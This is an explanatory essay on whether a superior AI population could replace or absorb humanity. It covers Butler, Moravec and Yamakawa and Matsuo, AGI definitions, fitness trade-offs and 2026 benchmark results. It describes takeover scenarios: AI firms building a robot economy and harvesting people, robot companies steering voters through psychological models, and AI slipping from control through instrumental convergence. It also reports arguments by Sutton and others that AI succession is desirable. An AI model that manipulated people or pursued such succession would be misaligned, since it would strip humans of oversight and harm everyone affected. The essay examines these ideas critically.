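# Could superior AI replace humanity? Adaptability, evolution and survival in the biosphere

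## What is the claim that superior AI would absorb or replace humanity?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that people are building their own successors. They argue that a population of AI systems that outdid people at everything would either replace or absorb humanity. In *replacement*, humans die out or dwindle to a remnant while AI takes their place. In *absorption*, humans continue only as parts or descendants of a combined human and machine system. The idea goes back at least to 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and most of its vocabulary still comes from evolutionary biology.

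Natural selection makes heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce more common over generations. *Fitness* is expected success in surviving and leaving copies in a given environment. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, measures it as the mean number of offspring that can themselves reproduce, so a parent with a thousand sterile offspring has a fitness of zero. Fitness is not a measure of worth, and a creature that is fit on sea ice may be unfit in a desert. A *niche* is the conditions a population lives in and the resources it uses. The *biosphere* is all living things on Earth, together with the air, water and soil they live in and help to maintain.

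An AI system of the current kind is partly information and partly physical equipment. The information is mainly a file of *weights*, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until the program gives useful output. Running the program takes specialised chips, a steady supply of electricity and a cooling system. The weight file is easy to copy exactly, as Hintze notes, but copying the equipment takes chip factories, power stations and everything that supplies them. A program that copied its own file onto a second rented server would add no hardware. "AI population" therefore means the AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that keep them running and copy them.

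### The argument in four premises

1. AI systems can become superior to people in every way that matters for survival.
2. They can form a population that maintains and copies itself.
3. That population will need resources that people need.
4. A superior population displaces or takes in an inferior one.

Therefore AI will replace or absorb humanity.

To be superior "in every way", AI would have to be at least as good as people at every ability that affects survival and reproduction, and better at some. A higher average would not be enough. Whether AI could meet this standard depends on which abilities count, how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar conditions, and whether machines would survive disasters better than people.

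The premise about a self-maintaining population raises the separate questions of whether AI systems would evolve by natural selection, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued, and whether an AI population could keep itself going if every human died. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a population that could do this "self-sufficient AI."

The claim that AI would compete with humanity for resources already has some support. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes data centres as competing with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and people for water and energy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Most goals such a system might pursue would take energy and computing infrastructure, so it would eventually divert resources from human use, in the extreme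 case by covering the planet with data centres. But machines do not need food or breathable air, so using the same power grid as people falls far short of sharing their niche. Hintze asks whether AI and people compete for one niche and says that he cannot answer. Comparing machines with living things in the biosphere shows how far their needs overlap.

The last premise is a generalisation from ecology, where "competitive exclusion" means that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot both persist. Its truth depends on whether a better competitor always drives out the other, whether trade would protect people from AI that is better at everything, and what it would mean for humanity to be absorbed.

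Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises about AI's abilities concern what AI systems *can* become and the conclusion concerns what *will* happen. The argument also needs the premise that people will build such a population and will not stop it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story that fills this gap. AI systems that run companies win a war with the help of human allies, then quietly build a fleet of robots and an economy that does not need people. Afterwards they harvest the biosphere, including humans, for building materials and fuel. Such a story can show that the steps fit together, but not how probable they are.

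### Butler and the dependence of machines

The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's book shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it, he compared the lever with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and observed that machines had developed much faster than animals and plants. He wrote that people were adding to machines' powers of self-regulation every day. He predicted that these powers would come to serve machines as intellect serves people, and that humans would become the inferior race.

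Butler expected humanity to be domesticated rather than wiped out, an outcome that the four-premise argument omits. He thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better tame than wild. He accepted that machines would become superior, but they still needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones, since they could not yet reproduce unaided. He recognized that this dependence might end, because machines might one day acquire reproductive organs of their own and it was in people's interest to supply them. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

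Butler's reasoning has lasted, though it is unclear how seriously he meant it. He later reworked the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, and he told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had meant the machine chapter only to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of Butler's guess about kind machines. In the model, AI instances either spend some of their resources on helping people or spend everything on replicating themselves. Helping slows the growth of a lineage (a family of instances with the same weights and infrastructure) in normal times. But a shared fault can strike a whole lineage at once, and people then do much of the repair. If they restore the helpful instances first, natural selection can favour helping without any machine intending to be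 kind.

Dependence alone is not enough to produce this. If people cannot tell helpful systems from the rest accurately enough, helpful systems get nothing back for their effort, and selection removes helping. Selection also removes it once machines can repair themselves beyond a certain level, even if human judgement is perfect. The model supports Butler on one point. Under its assumptions, machines that cannot restore themselves cannot drive human numbers to zero, because a shrinking humanity weakens the machines too. These results come from equations, not observation of real AI lineages, but they show how much Butler's reassurance depends on his remark about reproductive organs.

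### Moravec's superior competitors

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that more and more of culture is stored outside the body, in libraries and computers. Culture still depends on living people, but he argued that this will end once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Intelligence alone will not be enough. Culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next, which Moravec called a "genetic takeover".

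The best-known version of the remaining steps is in Moravec's later book *Robot*. It reached a wide public when the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Moravec's example is what happened after the Isthmus of Panama joined North and South America. Within a few thousand years, he wrote, placental mammals from the north, with only slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to stay alive.

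This account doesn't require robots to hate people or even notice them, which makes it harder to answer than stories of rebellion. It also explicitly assumes a completely free market, and Moravec immediately acknowledged that no such market exists. Governments collect taxes, and taxes on robot industries could keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a possible future in which voters lower the retirement age step by step towards birth and pay everyone a pension from taxes on automated companies. The companies' controlling software includes human rights and anti-trust law. People may become machines if they give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Growth has no limit elsewhere in the solar system, and an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to lose its material and useful thoughts to them. Moravec thought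 this might routinely happen to humans who stay too long on Earth, while others might negotiate good terms for their absorption. In this scenario, humans and machines coexist on Earth for a time before humans are absorbed or destroyed.

Voters are the weak point in this arrangement. Moravec also predicted that robot companies, competing for customers, would build detailed models of human psychology and use them to steer people as adults redirect toddlers. Voters steered in this way would be poorly placed to protect their own pension. By the time The Futurist (1999) summarised his forecast for 2050, Moravec was comparing future humans to animals in a nature preserve, or pets, which is close to the position Butler had described.

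### Yamakawa and Matsuo's life revolution

Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, AI researchers at the University of Tokyo, went further and recommended the handover in *Life revolution scenario* (2023). They assume that all life shares one ultimate goal, the survival of information. Technology has given the world's rulers the power to destroy it, and Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that humans are badly suited to rule. Like all life on Earth, humans belong to populations that multiply as long as resources last. These populations favour their own kind, fight over scarce resources and use up what they win. Better intentions will not change this, because thriftier groups lose out to greedier ones.

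Digital life could avoid this pattern. A digital individual can lie dormant and restart, so it can survive without staying active. Designers can build its successors to order using any design in the society, whereas animals can only vary what their parents had. Most individuals would stay dormant until needed, and a shared system would check that each one's goals served the common goal. The paper concludes that life as a whole would last longer if people gave up their position as "technological rulers" to such a society.

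The paper describes a "soft landing" for humans. Humans and machines benefit from each other while people can still do things that machines cannot. After that, only humans benefit, and nothing guarantees that the machines will keep their original friendly values. People would then need advocates who could keep up with the machines. The paper calls these advocates "digital sapiences", digital beings that carry on human culture and patterns of thought, some of them copies of particular people. In the final stage, such patterns may be the only human traces that survive. This is closer to absorption than to replacement, though the difference might not matter to a person with no digital copy.

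The case is weaker than its confident tone suggests. Yamakawa and Matsuo concede that their argument does not prove that information survival is life's goal; they adopt it because they have no better candidate. They explain why AI would slip out of human control by "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents with almost any final goal will seek survival and more resources. The same tendency ought to make a digital society seek ever more resources. They expect the system of shared goals to prevent this, so their argument depends on that system holding among machines more intelligent than any that exist today. They also list as a limitation that nobody has identified the technology that would make a digital society self-sustaining. With current methods, a complete self-replicating machine would be the size of a chip factory.

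### Information that people house and repair

An essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, centres on the same difficulty. Like Moravec, the essay distinguishes genetic information, which life stores in DNA, from cultural information, which people store in language, paper and memory chips. Cultural information is probably growing faster now, but if genetic information is damaged badly enough, civilisation disappears too. AI is cultural information, and for now it exists only in hardware that people build and maintain.

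To exist without people, AI would need robots to repair its hardware, recycle its materials and mine replacements, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed. Living things already do all this with molecular machines that maintain themselves and back one another up, and DNA stores a bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms. But computers process information faster than cells do, can grow larger than a brain, and can communicate without being limited by language. The essay leaves open whether those advantages will be enough, but firmly concludes that for now AI can take over only if people help it.

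This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever program could do without humanity tomorrow, but a weaker one to Moravec, who himself treated self-maintenance as the deciding step. People can also help without meaning to. A firm that builds a robot to service its data centre supplies one item on the essay's list.

### Possible, likely or good

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that replacement is possible, that it is likely, and that it would be good. Whether it is possible is mostly a question of engineering and biology. How likely it is also depends on what people choose to build and how governments and markets respond. Whether it would be good is an ethical question that facts about evolutionary fitness can't settle.

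The distinction matters for sceptical arguments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that fear of extermination by AI is misplaced. Animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for scarce resources, whereas AI developers select systems for usefulness, which tends to make them submissive and even sycophantic. This argument concerns likelihood and addresses only motive. In Moravec's market, people lose their livelihood to industries without anyone intending them harm. Butler noticed the same selection for usefulness in 1863 and thought it was how machines would come to rule.

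People who welcome succession give different reasons for it. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that robots would be a continuation of humanity and no more an extinction than a new generation of children is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found four speakers who reasoned that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. Yamakawa and Matsuo offer their plan as perhaps the next best option if humanity cannot stop fighting and wasting resources. Joy took Moravec's forecast seriously and was appalled by it, which is consistent because one can think an outcome likely and still work to prevent it.

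Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* essay, reports that Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that people should let the best minds win. Minds that win a competition are the best in the sense of being the fittest in that environment, but it takes a separate argument to show that they are also the ones that ought to exist.

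## What would "superior in every way" mean?

Researchers and companies have defined very capable AI in many ways, but not with the replacement argument in mind. Most of their definitions cover only thinking or paid work, not every ability that affects survival and reproduction. A machine could meet those definitions and still need a person to replace a failed power supply.

### What the usual definitions leave out

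In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition covers only intellectual activities and compares the machine with one person at a time. Good did not assume that the machine would displace anyone. His paper opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building one soon, and only briefly mentions the opposite possibility, that humanity will become "redundant".

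Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom among those domains. "Virtually all" allows for an exception, which might be the ability on which survival depends. Bostrom also wrote of a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind, as summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word "superintelligence" for intellectual feats that no collection of humans could perform. Both ideas suit a comparison of populations better than Good's definition does, but they still cover only intellectual ability.

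"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means something less extreme, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such work includes plumbing and surgery, so this definition covers physical abilities as well as mental ones. But much of what keeps a species going, such as carrying a child, healing a wound or fighting off an infection, is not paid work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and asks how an AI would "generate" a profit at all. Profit depends on customers and prices as well as ability.

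A third family of definitions borrows from psychological testing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares those ten with one version of the theory's full list, which has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill, all of which the digital test omits. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could score 95 percent on a cognitive test like this without being able to control a limb or find its way around a building.

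Some definitions do include the body. *Physical AI* (2026) describes "physical AGI" as an agent that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and learns new skills without being redesigned for each task. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) comes closest to the definition the replacement argument needs. It describes intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that allows an organism to learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. An octopus fits that description, but a language model that proves theorems on a rented server does not obviously fit it.

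These differences in wording have large effects on forecasts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart, but suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. Respondents to the occupations question had also just considered truck drivers and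 surgeons, which may have made full automation seem further off.

Later surveys asked about narrower milestones, so their dates are not forecasts of AI that is superior in every way. Grace and colleagues call their all-tasks milestone "high-level machine intelligence". *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed by the AI Futures Project gave a median date of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", a nearly identical name, but that survey counted only cognitive tasks. In spring 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that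 such AI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050.

### Dominance

"Superior in every way" becomes testable if "superior" means *dominant*. If A(t, e) and B(t, e) are the scores of populations A and B on trait t in environment e, then A dominates B when A(t, e) ≥ B(t, e) for every trait and every relevant environment, and A(t, e) > B(t, e) for at least one trait in at least one relevant environment.

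The table below applies this to four traits in two environments, one with a working electricity grid and one where the grid has been down for a long time. The scores, out of ten, are invented.

| Trait | AI, grid working | People, grid working | AI, grid failed | People, grid failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Making tools | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-repair | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
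| Making successors | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 8.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

AI's mean over all eight scores is about 7.1, against 6.0 for people. It scores higher than people on five, ties on two and scores lower on self-repair without the grid, so it does not dominate. If its planning score with a working grid were 100 instead of 10, its mean would rise to about 18, but it still would not dominate. It would dominate if its self-repair score without the grid rose from 4 to 7.

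Means can also mislead because they add scores that may need to be multiplied. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, a paper on animal signals, distinguishes cases in which the components of fitness add up from cases in which they multiply. With the grid down, AI and people tie at 23 each if the four scores are added. If the scores are multiplied, people lead by 1,050 to 960 because AI's weak self-repair lowers its total. Multiplication is the better model wherever one failure is fatal, as it would be for an animal with excellent eyesight but no liver.

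Dominance across m traits and n environments requires meeting m × n conditions. The table has eight, but sixteen abilities in ten environments would make 160. If AI had a 99% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have a 92% chance of meeting all eight but only a 20% chance of meeting all 160. The 20% figure is too low because real abilities are not independent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a better AI model usually improves at many things at once. Still, adding a trait or an environment can reveal a new loss but never cancels an existing one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the last 20 percent.

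Much depends on which environments count as "relevant". Someone who expects AI to win could reasonably object that a capable AI population would never let the grid fail, but the test would then be whether it could keep the grid running. A sceptic could cheat in the opposite direction by adding environments that will never occur.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a measurement that comes close to dominance for mental abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot where the system falls among the people on each faculty. The paper does not average the ten results, because a system with a serious weakness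 in one faculty will probably fail at some things that most people can do. Its most demanding profile is a score in the 99th percentile on all ten. A system with that profile would still not dominate humanity, since one person in a hundred, or tens of millions of people worldwide, would do better on any given faculty.

Tools complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems together with their built-in tools, and admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the comparison includes the AI population's robots and power plants, it should also include people's tractors, hospitals and computers. Arguably, it should also count AI as one of people's tools, for as long as it does what they ask. I. J. Good expected that people and machines working closely together would achieve the best intellectual results until someone built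 an ultraintelligent machine.

Dominance is a strict standard, and AI could displace people without meeting it, by doing better in the conditions that actually occur. Moravec's northern mammals did not have to beat the marsupials at everything to displace them. An AI population that falls short of dominance may still be dangerous, but anyone who expects it to win needs a reason other than its being "better at everything".

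### The Darwinian demon

Biologists have imagined a creature that is superior in every way. The *Darwinian demon*, a name that goes back to the ecologist Richard Law in 1979, maximises every component of fitness at once. It reproduces as soon as it is born, has infinitely many offspring and never dies. No such organism exists. As *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* summarises it, trade-offs between the components of fitness prevent an organism from maximising them all. These trade-offs are the starting point of life-history theory, the study of how living things divide their effort between growing, surviving and reproducing.

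The simplest trade-off comes from dividing a limited resource. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* describes an organism that divides a total R of some limiting resource, such as energy, among n uses, so R = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Putting more into one use leaves less for the others. Male howler monkeys with larger vocal organs, and so louder roars, have smaller testes and produce less sperm, according to *Revisiting Nature's "Unifying Patterns"*.

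A trait that helps an individual can also harm its lineage. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher David Klotz (2026) cites findings that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because big brains lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and limit litter size. Anyone who claims that AI is superior therefore has to specify whether they mean individual systems or the population over many generations.

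*Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* concludes that trade-offs are universal and that the demon therefore cannot evolve. This does not rule out a dominant AI, because a dominant population only has to do at least as well as one particular rival on every trait, while the demon has to reach the maximum on all of them. Suppose people have a budget of 10 and spend 5 on defence and 5 on reproduction. A rival with the same efficiency and a budget of 20 faces the same trade-off but can spend 10 on each, so it does better on both. The balance model allows for this, since R varies between individuals and can include skill at acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

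A design that is still far from its limits also faces weaker trade-offs. *Different but equal*, a critique of a theory in ecology, describes a boundary between the combinations of traits that physics and ecology permit and those they rule out. Species evolve towards that boundary, and until they reach it they can make some improvements without giving up other traits. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* suggests an example in phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that live by photosynthesis. The parts of the cell that capture light are rich in nitrogen, so a more efficient cell may need less light and less nitrogen at the same time. Computing hardware is less than a century old, and engineers probably have much more room for such improvements than evolution still has in the human body.

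### Trade-offs that bind machines

*Paleomimetics*, a paper on engineering lessons from fossils, traces trade-offs in organisms to limited energy, space, time and chemical elements. Machines need all four too, so they also face trade-offs. A robot with a bigger battery can work longer, but it uses part of the extra energy to carry the battery. A chip specialised for one kind of calculation does it quickly but does others badly or not at all. A spare generator is useful only when the main one fails, yet it uses metal and maintenance that could have gone into growth.

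Good saw the issue of spare capacity early. He wrote that neurons are unreliable and do not all last a lifetime, yet the brain is extremely efficient, which he credited partly to redundancy. A machine with reliable components would need less redundancy, and he thought it a great waste to have only a small share of a machine's components active at once. A designer who acted on this would get more computation per dollar, but the machine would have fewer ways to survive an unexpected fault.

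A population of different specialised machines can largely escape these limits if the machines are software. A data centre can load one specialist model after another onto the same chips, and each extra model needs little beyond storage, whereas a surgeon trains for years and cannot quickly become a welder. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) proposes combining language models with different strengths so that they cover each other's weaknesses.

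Hardware is less flexible, since a mining robot cannot turn into a machine for printing chips. The population has to build both and keep enough of each for bad years, and steel used for one is not available for the other. Specialisation therefore makes the budget R apply to the whole population instead of a single body. It also adds a coordination burden, because a shortage of one kind of machine can idle all the rest. Human societies already work like this. Variety alone would not make an AI population a demon, but the population could still dominate if it had a large enough budget and used it efficiently.

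### AI's uneven abilities in late 2026

Researchers call AI's present abilities "jagged", a term that comes from an experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the experiment, in which AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

Mathematics is at the high end. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner, in 17 years. Less than three years after the survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes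 in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the effort reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis.

Progress in software has been almost as fast. The Decoder reports in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a set success rate. For 80 percent success, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the length at 1.5 hours in April 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes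 in May. By December the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

An 80% success rate is useful to an employer who checks the results, but it would be poor for a population that had to keep itself alive. If ten such tasks depended on one another and nobody corrected the failures, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time. Klainerman notes that AI systems also still invent facts, quotations and references and state them with complete confidence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* adds that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a user can infer little about a particular answer from a good average.

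Memory and self-monitoring have been persistent weak points. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, and found the most serious gap in storing long-term memories. Early in 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, named learning on the job and flexible long-term memory as reasons why AI agents did worse on long, open-ended projects than on single tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) added metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. In its example, a coding agent may carry on as before after the kind of feedback that makes a student with a bad mark change course. The paper acknowledges that developers might fix this example before it appears in print, and lists of weaknesses in such a fast-moving field go out of date within months.

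Klainerman intends his objection to hold for longer. He argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that machines have not shown they can invent concepts on the scale of calculus or general relativity. He may be right, but nobody has a test for that ability, and very few humans would pass one. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medal winner, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at forming definitions and conjectures.

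By Good's definition, AI in December 2026 is not yet ultraintelligent, because it does not surpass people at *all* intellectual activities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025, because their standard requires parity with people across the whole range of abilities, and strength in some areas cannot make up for weakness in others. The replacement argument also requires physical abilities, and AI's are weaker still. But AI's strongest abilities have improved much faster than most researchers expected, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when the rest will catch up.

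### Fitness and worth

Some people would welcome an AI population that passed all these tests. Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that succession to AI is inevitable. He reasons that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can see such machines as their offspring and be proud of them. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, says the goal should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

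Sutton's last step is a claim about fitness and leaves open the question of worth. Klotz separates three kinds of value that debates about AI tend to conflate: *survival value*, a trait's contribution to the persistence of a species; *instrumental value*, its usefulness for other ends; and *moral value*, worth that does not depend on consequences. Inferring moral value from survival value is a form of the naturalistic fallacy. Cyanobacteria have lasted for around three billion years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000, yet hardly anyone thinks this gives the bacteria a better claim to the planet.

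Klotz also doubts Sutton's factual premise. He argues that human intelligence is a recent experiment and may be the only survival strategy in nature that endangers the species using it, for example through nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He expects artificial general intelligence to have the same weakness even if it shares human values. His argument depends on measuring success by persistence. Humans have done extraordinarily well in a short time if success is measured by geographic range or influence on other species. Still, he shows that intelligence and fitness are different, and that a mind could be admirable but short-lived.

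Faggella's proposal is harder to dismiss because he makes moral value a separate requirement rather than deriving it from power. Capability therefore doesn't prove that a successor is worthy. A supporter has to show that the successor's existence would be good in itself. For many philosophers, that depends on whether it has experiences, so that its life can go well or badly for it, and Faggella himself includes consciousness among the qualities to look for. If AI systems feel nothing, then on this view nobody on a planet full of brilliant machines would benefit from being there. Others hold that knowledge or beauty has value even when nobody enjoys it, so they could see some good in such a planet.

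Intelligence and consciousness are distinct, as Klotz notes, and a system might have one without the other, so scores in mathematics or software do not show whether it has experiences. Klainerman doubts that machines will ever be conscious. He argues that cameras and mechanical limbs do not provide hunger, pain or fear, and that saying consciousness will "emerge" from complexity, without describing how, explains nothing. His objection to this weak argument is fair, but it is not evidence that machines cannot be conscious. There is no agreed explanation of consciousness in brains, which limits confidence on both sides.

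Even proof that AI systems have rich and happy lives would not justify replacing anyone. Living people have claims of their own, just as a family keeps its right to its house even if the neighbours are happier. If AI systems have experiences, people would also have obligations towards them. Good asked in the 1960s whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. If machines can feel pain, those that people now retest, modify and retire have a moral claim on their makers long before they could replace anyone.

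## How well do AI systems adapt to conditions they have not met before?

*Adaptability* is the capacity to keep functioning when conditions change, whether through learning, redesign or evolution. A population of AI systems that outdid people at every known task could still die out in conditions nobody had foreseen, so the argument that AI could replace humanity holds only if AI is at least as adaptable as people. That is a high standard, because people settled deserts, rainforests, mountains and the Arctic with tools of stone, bone and hide.

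### Four timescales

People adapt on four timescales, and machines have a rough counterpart to each.

| Human adaptation | Typical time | Machine counterpart | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily adjustment | Hours to weeks | Hardware tolerance | Immediate |
| Individual learning | Seconds to years | Learning within a session or from saved records | Seconds to days |
| Culture | Years to many generations | Updates copied to every system | Minutes to days, once the update exists |
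| Genetic change | Usually thousands of years | Retraining and redesign | Months for a model, years for a new chip or factory |

Within about two weeks of moving to a hot climate, a person starts to sweat sooner and more heavily, which helps them cope with the heat but uses more water. A machine's heat tolerance comes from its design. Ordinary commercial chips work between about 0 and 70 °C, and running one near the upper limit for a month wears it out faster without improving its tolerance.

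Individual learning takes time, and people make mistakes along the way. AI systems mostly learn in a more restricted way, because developers freeze a model's weights before release. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that nothing the system meets afterwards changes the model itself. The system can still use its *context*, the material it is currently processing. The software around the model, called a *harness*, can save notes and feed them back in later.

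Culture is what people learn from one another. Each generation keeps most of what earlier ones worked out and adds a little, so a group ends up with techniques that no member could have invented alone. Every child needs years to learn these techniques, but a company can send an improved AI model to all the machines that run it within hours, for little more than the cost of moving the data.

Genetic change is slow and harsh because a useful variant spreads only as people without it leave fewer descendants. The ability to digest milk in adulthood took thousands of years to become common in some populations. Retraining a leading AI model costs well over $100 million, but it takes months, and the new version can replace the old one without anyone dying. People still direct the work. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's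 model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading," Anthropic meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

### Games without instructions

A test of adaptation has to be new to the system taking it. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Extra actions lower the score, so trying everything is a poor strategy. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed that level.

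The leading systems scored below 1% in March on the test run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation's list of scores, *Results*, gives 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

Better memory accounts for part of that rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% and 100%. The fairer comparison for OpenAI's models is therefore between 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September, still an eightfold rise in eight weeks.

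ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two participants finished each game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a San Francisco centre, with one attempt at each game they saw. In the 25 games with published results, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The best AI systems now do far better than that. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

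The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for at most 110 games, or at least $171 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. The energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. This difference would matter to a machine population only if it were short of power.

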